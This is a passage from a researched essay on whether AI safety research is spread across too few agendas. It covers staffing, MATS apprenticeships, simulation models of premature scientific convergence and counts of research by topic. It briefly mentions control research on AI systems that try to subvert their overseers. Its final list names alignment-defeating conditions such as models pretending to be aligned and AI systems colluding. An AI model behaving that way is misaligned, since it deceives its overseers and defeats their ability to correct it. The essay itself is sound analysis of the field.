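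This is good evidence about what employers want, but employers are an odd group to ask about new agendas. Small organisations usually form around the vision of one Connector, so they have little use for a second. A commenter on the report compared asking them about Connectors to asking companies how many chief executives they need. Someone with a very different idea might have to start a new organisation, and *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organisations. Low demand for new agendas could partly result from such decisions.

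A backlog of experiments also doesn't show that they are valuable, because any productive agenda generates more questions than its researchers can answer, even if it will never make anyone safer. Another commenter expected diminishing returns, because the first hundred people working on interpretability would already have taken most of the easy opportunities. The reply was that interviewees worked on many different agendas, and that each agenda could probably absorb more than a hundred Iterators if it had enough managers and money. That is an informed guess. It also makes the labour shortage a weaker argument for concentration, since the extra workers would join a variety of agendas. Karnofsky's 39 projects are fairly varied too.

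The kind of labour in short supply has changed as well. By late 2025, MATS's interviewees still preferred Iterators, but the main bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. MATS concluded that training people to set new agendas might be more valuable than training people to work on existing ones. In 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, argued that one of the largest gaps was in competent generalists such as programme managers, operations staff and founders. So there probably is a shortage of labour, but it extends beyond people who run experiments, and AI may relieve the shortage of experimenters first.

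### How many agendas a fixed staff can sustain

A field with good ideas can still spread its researchers too thinly. In reply to a reader, yams and colleagues suggested that five Iterators, one manager and one Connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators by themselves. Suppose an agenda needs a team of seven and smaller teams produce nothing. Then 70 researchers can sustain at most ten agendas, and if they split into 14 teams of five, no agenda produces anything.

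Suppose each properly staffed agenda has an independent 10% chance of working, and adding more people doesn't improve that chance. Ten such agendas have a 65% chance of at least one success, as in the earlier example, while five teams of 14 have only about a 41% chance. On these numbers, the field should run as many agendas as it can properly staff.

The answer changes if nobody knows the minimum team size. Suppose it is equally likely to be seven or 14. Ten teams of seven have a 65% chance of success if the minimum is seven and no chance if it is 14, which averages to about 33%. Five teams of 14 have a 41% chance in both cases. A planner who is unsure how many people an agenda needs should therefore run fewer agendas than the lower estimate allows, even if adding people beyond the minimum doesn't improve a team's chances. I think this is the best argument for concentration, because it holds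 even when the agendas are equally promising.

Real agendas don't all need the same number of people. Wentworth told AXRP that most of the substantive alignment research at the time was best done independently, although he expected this to change as the field matured. If one person can explore a new theoretical idea, a field of 70 could keep four teams of 14 and still have 14 people working alone on new ideas. An idea would take many people only once it needed a team.

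The number of people who can supervise a team may matter more than the total number of staff. If only four of the 70 can, the field can sustain only four supervised agendas, however it divides the other 66.

### Apprenticeship and the argument over MATS

Apprenticeship is one way to produce more researchers, and eventually more leaders. According to yams and colleagues, someone with proven technical ability can become a useful Iterator fairly quickly if they have a problem to work on and a supportive community. Training a Connector takes much longer, because they have to practise reasoning about AI safety with experts, who are usually busy. MATS's research phase lasted only ten weeks at the time, so it preferred applicants who already had most of the skills they needed.

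Working closely with an experienced researcher can also teach skills that are hard to write down. Wentworth described asking his apprentice to sketch the mental picture behind some mathematics the apprentice had just written, and the apprentice didn't have one. After a few exercises, Wentworth saw a marked improvement within a week or two. One anecdote from a teacher is weak evidence, but Wentworth himself wants more original work, and an apprenticeship needn't consist of learning to carry out the mentor's agenda.

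*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* questioned whether the programme taught enough of these broader skills. The letter argued that university students learn the philosophy and methods of science from their advisers over several years, while MATS had only a few months. Its writer looked through the previous cohort's seminars and found little on research strategy beyond a debate about how much to invest in interpretability. The letter asked for direct teaching on how science works and how to choose a research strategy, particularly for people who would go on to work independently.

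One commenter replied that the letter was wrong on several points and that treating MATS as an incubator for independent researchers might be a mistake, because part of its purpose was to place people in existing organisations. The organisers replied that they wanted both to prepare people for existing organisations and to help create new ones. They said they trained fellows in breadth, depth and originality, which included identifying threats and breaking problems down in new ways. They had already run workshops on research strategy, and staff outside the mentors' teams gave individual advice on it. But they did not endorse "maximizing originality". The letter's writer welcomed the answer and said that MATS seemed to be doing most of what the letter had asked for.

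The two sides were therefore closer than the letter suggests. Its writer wanted newcomers to think harder about strategy, but did not want a large number of new approaches. Adam Shimi set up Refine because he wanted many new approaches, though he later doubted that this was the right goal.

MATS's more recent descriptions of itself still leave some room for originality but put more emphasis on supplying researchers. In 2025, its *Program Overview* said that fellows usually chose a direction with their mentors and should develop their own as the programme continued. About a month in, each fellow wrote a plan describing the threat they hoped to address and how their work would help. In its call for the Winter 2027 programme, MATS describes itself as "dedicated to solving the talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research. In 2026 it moved to three fellowships a year and added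 a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. It also has a theory track.

The results suggest that apprenticeship is good for producing people who stay in the field and sometimes start organisations. By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows, and around 10% of its alumni had cofounded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how many would have done so anyway, and new start-ups may pursue existing research agendas. In MATS's own interviews, some organisations said that a three-month project was often too short to tell independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. Employers also relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they knew, which could favour newcomers whose work looks familiar.

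### The factual questions behind the disagreement

People who want more approaches and people who want fewer can agree on most of the logic above. They differ mainly in how they would answer these questions:

- How much of the agreement among researchers comes from separate looks at the evidence, and how much from shared teachers, funders and a preference for tractable problems?
- Do researchers already know which questions they need to answer, as Karnofsky's list of projects suggests, or was Wentworth right that they don't?
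- How long does a new agenda take to produce a usable method, with AI doing some of the work, and how does that compare with the time left before dangerous AI arrives?
- How many people does an agenda need before it produces anything, and at what size do extra people stop helping much?
- Do researchers who start on a mentor's agenda later develop different ones, and do they do so more or less often than similar people who started alone?

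## Whether sharing results quickly makes a community drop good ideas

Researchers who share results quickly give one another more evidence, which ought to help them choose between approaches. But if everyone sees the same unlucky early results, they may all abandon a good method at the same time. Philosophers of science have studied this risk mainly with computer simulations. It is serious under some conditions and negligible under many others.

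### The basic model

Zollman (2007) used a model from economics to study how scientists learn from one another. He found that a community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results, although it takes longer to reach the right answer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who must choose between two drugs. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new drug works either a little more often or a little less often, and the doctors don't know which. In fact it is better. Each round has four steps:

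1. Each doctor starts with some level of confidence, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is the better one.
2. Doctors whose confidence is above 0.5 give the new drug to all their patients that round, and the others give the old drug.
3. Each doctor sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
4. She updates her confidence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

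Suppose for simplicity that the new drug works either 60% or 40% of the time. A success is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, so each success multiplies the odds in favour of that rate by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. A doctor who is 70% confident in the higher rate has odds of about 2.3 to 1. If she then sees three more failures than successes, her confidence falls to about 41%, and she goes back to the old drug.

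The old drug's success rate is already known, so doctors learn nothing new by prescribing it. A doctor who goes back to it can learn about the new drug only from colleagues who still use it, and if every doctor goes back, the community stops learning about the new drug. Doctors who wrongly favour the new drug keep collecting evidence about it, so that mistake corrects itself.

The doctors never try the drug that looks worse just to find out more. Scientists also have reasons to behave this way. They get jobs and grants for short-term success, and each would rather let somebody else spend time on the unpromising option.

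Zollman compared three ways of connecting three to ten people. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. In a cycle, people form a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. A wheel adds one person in the middle of the ring who is connected to everyone. People in the complete network learned fastest but were the most likely to settle on the worse option, while those in the cycle were slower but more reliable. He found the same trade-off when he tried every possible network of six people.

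### A worked example

A simpler version of the problem can be worked out by hand. Suppose an old method succeeds half the time and a new one 60% of the time. Three teams try the new method, and each drops it if it observes a success rate below half.

A single team that runs ten trials will drop the better method if it sees four or fewer successes, which has a probability of about 0.17. If the three teams pool their results, they have 30 trials and will drop the method if they see 14 or fewer successes, which has a probability of about 0.10. Pooling therefore makes each team less likely to drop the better method, but if one team drops it, they all do, because they see the same results.

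If the teams keep their results to themselves, they all drop the method only if each is unlucky separately, which has a probability of 0.17 cubed, or about 0.005. The community is therefore roughly 20 times less likely to lose the method than when the teams share results. But the teams disagree more often, because the probability that at least one drops it is about 0.42.

Teams that never share results each have a 17% chance of ending up with the inferior method, compared with 10% if they pool their results. Isolation helps only if a team that kept the better method can later show its results to the teams that dropped it. Zollman's sparse networks work because results spread slowly but everyone is still connected.

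The teams could also protect the method while sharing all their results. If they agree not to drop it before they have run 100 trials between them, the probability of a joint mistake falls to about 0.017. If one team commits to keep testing whatever the early results, the method survives for as long as the commitment lasts.

Isolation also matters less when teams have plenty of evidence. With 100 trials per team, the teams that pool their results would drop the better method only about once in 5,000 cases.

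### The ulcer case

The history of peptic ulcers is the usual real-life example of shared results leading a community to drop a good idea. In 1875 two bacteriologists suggested that bacteria caused ulcers, and around the same time others began to suspect excess stomach acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. According to the standard account, his widely read study persuaded almost everyone to drop the bacterial theory, and doctors spent the next three decades treating acid.

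In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was the main cause of peptic ulcers. Colleagues were so sceptical that Marshall drank a culture of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, found that researchers had nearly abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published. This is evidence against the standard account, which fits Zollman's model because every doctor who trusted Palmer's large study was being reasonable. Radomski and colleagues searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 mentioned acid and only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, just one of them in any detail. The search could have missed some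 papers, especially in other languages, but it would have to have missed a great many for the standard account to be right.

Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the theory's decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and other researchers couldn't reproduce their findings. Ulcers became much more common among soldiers in the Second World War, which encouraged doctors to blame stress. Surgeons had also started cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and the operation seemed to work.

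Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a flawed study could have misled everyone simply by being widely read. Two researchers had already warned that this kind of staining was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper. A mistaken result that spreads widely also reaches more people who might spot the mistake. Radomski and colleagues think a replacement example would be hard to find, because a good theory that gets rejected too early usually keeps some supporters, and the field splits.

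The ulcer case is still a good example of premature convergence, because researchers dropped a correct idea and took decades to return to it. Fast communication probably wasn't the cause. The apparent success of acid treatments seems a more likely cause, and it would have drawn researchers away from the bacterial theory even if they had read each other's papers more slowly.

### Stubborn researchers

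A community can also protect a good idea if some of its members are hard to persuade. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a later version of the model in which people start with beliefs of different strengths. Two numbers, α and β, represent each person's belief about a method and act like counts of remembered successes and failures. The person's estimate of the method's success rate is α/(α + β). After *s* successes in *n* new trials, the estimate becomes (α + *s*)/(α + β + *n*).

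Suppose two researchers both think a method works 60% of the time, but one has α = 3 and β = 2, while the other has α = 300 and β = 200. Both then see four successes in ten trials. The first researcher's estimate falls to 47%, which is low enough to switch to a method that works half the time. The second's is still just under 60%, so that researcher keeps testing the method and produces more evidence for everyone.

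In simulations with seven people, the cycle did best when initial beliefs were weak, and the complete network did best when they were extremely strong. Stubborn people don't drop an idea after a few bad results, but they also need a lot of evidence before they abandon a bad one. Stubbornness and poor connections each preserve variety for a while, but together they can preserve it for too long. When people were both stubborn and poorly connected, many communities had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

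For AI safety, this suggests that a team devoted to an unpopular agenda can be useful to people who think the agenda is wrong, provided the team publishes its findings and its members can eventually change their minds. A field of committed groups that ignored one another would lose the benefit of both.

### How narrow the conditions are

Zollman's original simulations made the choice between methods very difficult. The new method worked 50.1% of the time, and each scientist who used it ran 1,000 trials a round. On average, that produces only two more successes than failures, while chance typically moves the difference by about 32, so a scientist learns almost nothing from one batch of 1,000 results.

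Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model at least 10,000 times with each of many other settings. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage fell below 2% when the new method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared when it worked 52.5% of the time. The advantage was larger when scientists ran fewer trials per round.

The difference in accuracy also shrank in larger communities. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs, and the cycle did so in every run. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few people would wait almost a hundred times as long to remove an error rate below 1%.

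Secrecy helps, then, only when a small community has little data and the options are nearly equal. AI safety may fit part of this description, because some agendas have few researchers and their experiments are hard to interpret. But nobody knows whether the best agendas are nearly equal, and if one is much better than the rest, slow communication would only delay its adoption. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that the remedy is odd, because people would share less just when good evidence is scarce.

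Some researchers prefer to have people keep testing options that look worse, or to require more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. A related model compared two networks of eight people: a cycle, in which each person shares results with two neighbors, and a complete network, in which everyone shares with everyone. The cycle did better when each person tried the apparently worse option 5% of the time, but the complete network did better when they tried it 35% of the time. People who explore enough can share all their results without everyone settling on the worse option.

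In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compare five influences on premature convergence: network density, community size, the strength of initial beliefs, adaptive learning methods, and weak ties. They find that reducing connections is only one way to make a community more accurate, and that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources. If timelines are short, the AI safety community may not have those resources to spare.

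The quality of what people share matters as well as the quantity. Angere and Olsson (2016) found that denser networks can improve a group's performance if people pass on only information they are highly certain of and don't repeat it without new evidence. Otherwise, more connections let more poor information through. A reader who sees ten forum posts about one experiment could easily treat them as ten separate reasons to change agenda.

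### Copying the best approach

In the models so far, scientists choose between two known options. Real researchers have many more, and working on one approach can lead them to another. To represent this, modellers often describe an approach as a string of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a certain tool or make a certain assumption. With 20 choices there are just over a million possible approaches. The value of each choice depends on some of the others, so a community can get stuck at a local optimum.

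*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) cites earlier simulations in which copying the most successful approach impeded innovation. Those simulations compared two communities of 100 agents. In one, agents periodically copied the best approach among their neighbours. In the other, they copied a randomly chosen neighbour whose approach was better than their own. Between rounds of copying, agents in both communities changed one choice at a time and kept the changes that helped.

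Agents who copied the best approach were ahead at first, but those who copied any approach better than their own ended up with better ones. Suppose three teams have approaches that score 5, 6 and 8. If every team copies the best, they all move to the 8. If teams copy anything better, the team with the 5 may move to the 6 instead, so someone keeps working on the 6. This helps if small improvements could turn the 6 into a 10 but the 8 only into a 9.

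Adding connections hurt the community whose members copied the best approach, but the other community did well even when highly connected. People can therefore communicate a lot without converging too early, as long as they don't all switch to whichever approach is currently best. The other community's advantage was less reliable when members copied each other every round, because they had little time to improve an approach before leaving it.

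This remedy is easier for a researcher to follow than working on something that looks hopeless, because nobody has to move to an approach that seems worse than their own. But researchers are still tempted to cheat, because in communities where only some agents copied the best, the copiers did better early on and later benefited from what the others had discovered. A researcher who needs a job next year has a good reason to join the most successful agenda and leave the second best to somebody else.

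Researchers may also disagree about what counts as a better approach. One may want a method that works on current models, while another cares only about systems much more capable than people. *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) simulated communities in which scientists gave different scores to the same approach. These communities gained a lot when members shared every approach they had explored, including those they had rejected, because another scientist could find a rejected approach very useful.

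Researchers can follow Angere and Olsson's advice to share only what is certain and still describe freely what they tried, as long as they are strict about the claims they make. For example, an AI safety team could publish a method that failed its own test, without suggesting that the method works, and let people with other aims decide whether to use it.

### Pressure to conform

Scientists can also abandon a good method while still believing in it. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) applies the same kind of network model to people who want to fit in with their colleagues as well as choose the better option.

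Suppose a researcher thinks a new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%, so switching is worth 10 points to her. Suppose also that she loses 4 points for each colleague who uses a different method from hers, through awkward conversations, lost collaborators or doubtful referees. If two colleagues use the old method, she loses 8 points and still uses the new one. If a third joins them, she loses 12 and goes back to the old method. She still thinks the new method is better, but she has stopped producing evidence that might persuade the others.

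More data might not help a researcher who conforms even though she already believes the right thing. She needs some protection from the consequences of acting on that belief, such as a secure grant or a few allies. Conformity can also keep a field divided. One network in the 2018 paper has two groups joined by a single link, and within each group everyone knows everyone else. Even a researcher at one end of that link has most of her colleagues in her own group, so she might keep following their practice after learning that the other group has a better one.

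Other simulations suggest that communities made up of different social groups suffer less from mild conformity, because people feel less pressure to copy members of another group. This is a reason to bring in people from other disciplines, provided they don't quickly adopt the habits of the group they join.

### When researchers misjudge success

In most of these models, scientists can see how well an approach has worked. Louis and Dubova dropped that assumption. They ran 2,301 simulations in which 20 to 200 artificial scientists investigated a made-up world with some real patterns and a lot of noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network trained to predict the results of experiments. The scientists could share data and copy parts of one another's theories.

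Louis and Dubova measured how well each scientist's theory fitted the data that scientist had collected, and how well it described the artificial world itself. The scientists, who could see only the fit to their own data, consistently overestimated how well their theories did, and they overestimated more as the world became more complex.

The gap was also larger when scientists strongly preferred to copy theories that looked successful. This preference, which Louis and Dubova call success bias, made theories look slightly better on average but actually made them slightly worse. Its effects were much stronger on a community's worst theories, which it improved (a correlation of 0.36), and on its best theories, which it damaged (a correlation of -0.57). Predictions by scientists studying the same part of the world varied about a quarter as much under high success bias as under low.

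Part of the problem was overfitting, where a theory matches accidents in the data instead of a real pattern. Theories with room for more detail were more prone to overfitting, and they impressed other scientists. Louis and Dubova searched for the social arrangements that made theories look most successful and found that these combined strong success bias with highly detailed theories. These arrangements ranked around the 81st percentile for apparent success but only around the 32nd for actual success.

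Louis and Dubova think success bias does the most harm when the result depends on the best idea a community finds. It does less harm, and may even help, when the aim is to avoid bad ideas. AI safety research probably includes both kinds of problem. A field looking for one method that could control a very capable system needs its best idea to be excellent. Copying successful practice makes more sense for a company that relies on several layers of protection, because it may gain more from replacing the weakest layer.

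The worry about misjudged success applies strongly to AI safety, because researchers can test their methods only on the systems they have. A technique that works well on today's models may depend on their quirks. But the simulations are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a real field, because in each one all the scientists followed the same strategy and could hold only one theory at a time.

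### Holding rival theories

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models scientists who can keep two theories in mind, using the eighteenth-century dispute about burning as its example. Under the phlogiston theory, burning materials release a substance and should lose mass, whereas under the oxygen theory they take up oxygen and should gain mass.

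The "pluralist" agents kept a separate set of predictions for each theory and tracked how much they favoured one over the other. The "monist" agents had only one set of estimates, which they adjusted as evidence arrived. After 80 rounds of evidence that materials lose mass, the evidence began to indicate a gain. The pluralists were uncertain for a time and then switched theories. The monists could change their estimates of the mass but could not represent a change of explanation.

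Hallgren and colleagues also varied what pluralist agents told each other. In one test, four agents saw the new evidence clearly and 20 saw only faint signs of it. The 20 came to favour the oxygen theory within the simulated period only if agents shared how strongly they favoured each theory. When agents shared only each theory's predictions, the 20 became somewhat more accurate but changed their minds even more slowly than they did with no communication.

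When researchers share results, they can report what they would expect if a theory were true, or how strongly the evidence favours it over a rival. The difference could matter to people as well as to AI agents that share a forum. If an interpretability team reports only its measurements, a reader who works on something else may not realise that those measurements count against a rival explanation.

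Sharing verdicts helped here because the four well-informed agents were right. If misleading data had led them to the wrong verdict, sharing it would presumably have spread the mistake, which is Zollman's original concern. Hallgren and colleagues don't claim to have shown that pluralism improves discovery. Both theories remained available throughout, and the agents did not choose their own experiments, so no agent had to give up anything to keep an unpopular theory available.

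### Remedies that a field could use

Deliberately slowing communication is a poor remedy for most fields. Researchers want to share their work and have many ways to do it. Holding fewer conferences and publishing journals more slowly would delay useful findings along with misleading ones. A community that slowed communication too much could end up permanently divided.

Separating teams temporarily is more practical. When the Event Horizon Telescope project produced images of a black hole, four teams worked on the data in isolation and then compared their images. Because the teams had not influenced one another, their agreement was better evidence that the images were accurate. AI safety teams could similarly analyse the same model separately before discussing it. This would help keep their tests varied, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone was pursuing a different agenda.

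Funders are in a better position to protect unpopular agendas. They could spend most of their money on the approaches that look best and reserve the rest for others. Individual scientists have little reason to explore on everyone's behalf, so funders may have to offer longer grants or other compensation for the greater risk of finding nothing. They could also weight the kind of lottery Krakovna suggested, so that stronger proposals have a better chance. This is most useful when experts disagree about which ideas are promising and there is time to find out.

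Switching is hard in some fields because researchers need new equipment or years of retraining. In those fields, supporting a few groups that stay with a neglected approach is better than asking everyone to spend a little time on it. Many AI safety researchers could probably switch fairly easily, but one who has spent years on the mathematics behind an agenda could not. How much protection neglected agendas need depends on how AI safety work is spread across agendas.

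In some simulations, a small group that reads everyone else's results but keeps its own private tends to reach the truth more often than the rest. The others have less evidence, so they spend longer exploring, and the secretive group learns from everything they try. The wider community may settle on the worse option. AI companies can be in the same position as the secretive group if they follow public safety research and withhold their own. One proposal is to require companies to publish after a delay, so that they still have a reason to fund the work.

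Other mechanisms that preserve variety in simulations would be hard to recommend. A little confirmation bias can help a group by keeping people attached to ideas they would otherwise drop, and distrust between groups can have a similar effect. But nobody knows how to give a field the right amount of either, and few researchers would want to work in a place that tried. People who are ignored because of who they are can also preserve a neglected idea, but they lose credit for it. Listening to them would be fairer and would let the rest of the field learn from what they found.

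### What the simulations can tell a real field

Simulations let researchers study questions they couldn't test directly. Zollman (2025) points out that one could perhaps rearrange the contacts of five or ten people in a laboratory, but hardly those of a thousand. A modeller also knows which option is better and can check whether the simulated community found it, which AI safety researchers can't do with real research agendas.

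Simulations are good at showing that a problem is possible and how it might arise. Zollman's model shows that sharing more evidence can make a community less reliable, which someone could reasonably have doubted before his work. The worked example with three teams shows why. The need for some transient diversity also appears in many different models, so it deserves more confidence than any single way of producing that diversity.

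Policy is hard to derive from these models. Modellers who simulated different kinds of communication under identical conditions found quite different effects, so whether sharing results quickly does harm depends partly on how they define communication. Direct evidence is limited. Rosenstock and colleagues mention two experiments that found some evidence for an effect like Zollman's, including one in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. The ulcer case once looked like the best historical support, but it probably had other causes.

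To apply the models with any confidence, AI safety researchers would need to know how much their agendas differ in value, how noisy their evidence is, and how quickly people switch agendas after a bad result. They could begin to measure how quickly people switch by following researchers over time, but the value of an agenda is much harder to measure.

The models also start with the options already in place. Even in the landscape models, where agents discover combinations they have never tried, the modeller has chosen the parts. A simulation can therefore show how a community might lose a good agenda, but not whether anyone would think of an agenda the modeller left out.

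## How concentrated AI safety research is, and whether it corrects itself

How much AI safety research could lose by settling on one agenda too early depends on how researchers divide their work now. Several people have counted papers, staff or grants by topic, but their results differ a lot, mostly because they define safety research and its topics differently.

### Entropy and the effective number of approaches

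A simple count of agendas treats one with 300 researchers and one with three as equals. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, takes their sizes into account. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the work that goes to agenda *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

*H* is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which agenda a randomly selected researcher works on. With eight equally staffed agendas, each question can rule out half of those left, so three questions are enough and the entropy is 3 bits.

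The effective number of approaches, 2 to the power *H*, is the number of equally popular agendas that would give the same *H*. For eight equal agendas it is 8. If 65% of researchers instead work on one agenda and 5% on each of seven others, the large agenda contributes 0.65 × 0.62, or about 0.40 bits, to *H*, and each small one contributes 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.22 bits. The total is about 1.9 bits, so the effective number is about 3.8. The field still has eight agendas, but it is slightly less diverse than a field with four equal ones.

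The score depends heavily on who draws up the list of agendas. If somebody splits the 65% agenda into 13 sub-agendas of 5% each, the effective number rises from 3.8 to 20, even though no researcher has changed what they do. An agenda with a small share also isn't necessarily neglected. In a field of 1,000 people, 5% is 50 people, which may be plenty for a young idea.

### What researchers publish

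*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the newest large count. It used language models to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 as safety research. Three of the 19 topics make up 72% of these papers: interpretability (35%), red-teaming of models (19%) and alignment training (18%). The entropy of the topic distribution is 2.8 bits, the same as if the papers were split evenly among about 6.9 topics. The research is therefore spread quite unevenly, but it is far from concentrated on a single topic.

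Company research looks a little narrower. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were on better ways of using human feedback and 24% were on mechanistic interpretability. The effective number of categories was about 5.5 out of 11. Delaney et al. put each paper in only one category and could not count work that the companies kept private.

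By contrast, the 2025 review that sorted technical safety work into 74 agendas makes the field look spread out. Its 772 listings include some papers and posts more than once. The largest agenda, red-teaming, has only 7% of the listings, and the effective number of agendas is about 56. But the review also groups the agendas into seven broad families, and if each family counts as one approach, the effective number falls to about 5.2.

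| Work counted | Period | Topics | Largest topic | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 2020–2025 | 19 | Interpretability, 35% | 6.9 |
| Papers from three companies | January 2022–July 2024 | 11 | Human feedback, 39% | 5.5 |
| Papers and posts, by agenda | Year to November 2025 | 74 | Red-teaming, 7% | 56 |
| The same papers and posts, by family | Year to November 2025 | 7 | Methods that treat the model as a black box, 29% | 5.2 |

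People can therefore cite the same list whether they think the field has a handful of bets or dozens. To tell who is right, we'd need to know whether agendas in the same family can fail separately.

The review also has ordinary errors. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. AE Studio found that three outputs in the entry on its own work had correct links but titles that a language model had apparently made up. The entry also listed a critique that did not exist. The compilers updated the post. The faulty titles wouldn't change the number of listings, but AE Studio could not say how many other entries had similar problems.

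### What the paper counts leave out

Conference papers are a poor guide to some of the topics that worry safety researchers most. Silva found only two papers on control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3% of the total. Silva's count left out workshops, preprints and company reports. The 2025 review, which included them, listed 22 outputs on control in a single year.

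A falling share can also wrongly suggest that researchers have abandoned a subject. In Silva's data, there were six papers on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282.

A larger problem is that people define safety differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broad definition that included robustness, the ability of a model to cope with unusual inputs. Silva's collection contained some of the papers they had labelled as safety, but Silva's classifiers put only 27% of these under safety, with about a third under reliability and another third under general machine learning. The two classifications agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

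Some subjects fall outside every safety topic, so their absence does not affect the effective number. Silva examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people and found that eight of the 2,182 papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. This is partly because most work on social bias counted as ethics under the definitions used. But researchers have also found that safety measures such as toxicity filters can harm speakers of African American English, and they published those findings as ethics too.

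Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher in each camp were connected by five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the camp labels were random. Earlier models suggest that loosely connected groups can preserve good ideas, but only if the ideas eventually spread between groups.

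The camps may be less separate than these figures suggest. Just over half of authors with at least two papers had work matching keywords from both fields. The links between the camps depend on a few people, but most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with the divide. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the camp labels at random.

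Companies and universities also choose different topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities, up to March 2025. Company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing, mostly before release, while work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues blame this partly on commercial incentives.

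Incentives are a weaker explanation for the gap that most worries the researchers. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, but the share was just 6% for the universities, which have no product to protect. These figures rely on keywords in titles and abstracts, so they could miss relevant papers in both groups.

### Staff and money

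Estimates of staff are rougher than counts of papers. One headcount in September 2025 put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 600, up from about 300 in 2022. It covered 70 entries for organisations, found with the help of an AI search tool and checked on their websites. One organisation appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. A reader objected that many people work on safety at universities or firms that don't describe themselves as safety organisations.

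The headcount also gives each organisation a single category, so it doesn't show how people divide their time. All 40 researchers attributed to Anthropic are counted under interpretability, where they make up about a third of the total, although Anthropic also has people working on other things.

The 2025 review estimated staff for each agenda separately, often with very wide ranges. It estimated that 10 to 100 people worked on monitoring models' written reasoning, 100 to 200 on reverse engineering networks, and three on one mathematical agenda. Its estimate for the routine work of adjusting models to behave better was over 500 "in some sense", nearly as many people as the headcount found in the whole technical field. How concentrated safety research looks depends heavily on whether those 500 are counted as part of it.

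More organisations don't necessarily mean more approaches. A dataset of the field's history up to June 2026, covering 323 events and 18 research directions, lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, more than in any other year. Several of them, including Goodfire, Transluce, Simplex and Tilde, work on interpretability. Anthropic appears in more of the events since 2024 than anyone else. The dataset's compiler warns that recent years have more entries partly because the research on them was more thorough.

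Grants in the same dataset total about $764 million. Open Philanthropy, the British government's AI safety institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for 63% of this, although the British figure includes announced budgets as well as money already paid out. Field-building, such as fellowships and general support for new researchers, received 43%, and evaluations received about $97 million.

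Interpretability is the most published topic in the field but received only about $1 million in grants, mostly because its funding comes largely from other sources. AI companies pay their own interpretability researchers, and Goodfire raised $50 million from investors, which the dataset lists separately from grants. A funder who looked only at the grant figures would wrongly conclude that one of the best-staffed topics urgently needs money.

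Funding can also shift quickly. In 2026, Resolution received $160 million, which isn't in the dataset and is almost as much as all the individual Open Philanthropy grants recorded there combined.

### Different names for the same bet

A field could score well on entropy and still be fragile if its approaches would all fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, took seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one:

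- developers are unwilling to pay for the technique or accept worse performance;
- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave in many other areas;
- judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it;
- systems behave well in training but generalise from it in dangerous ways.

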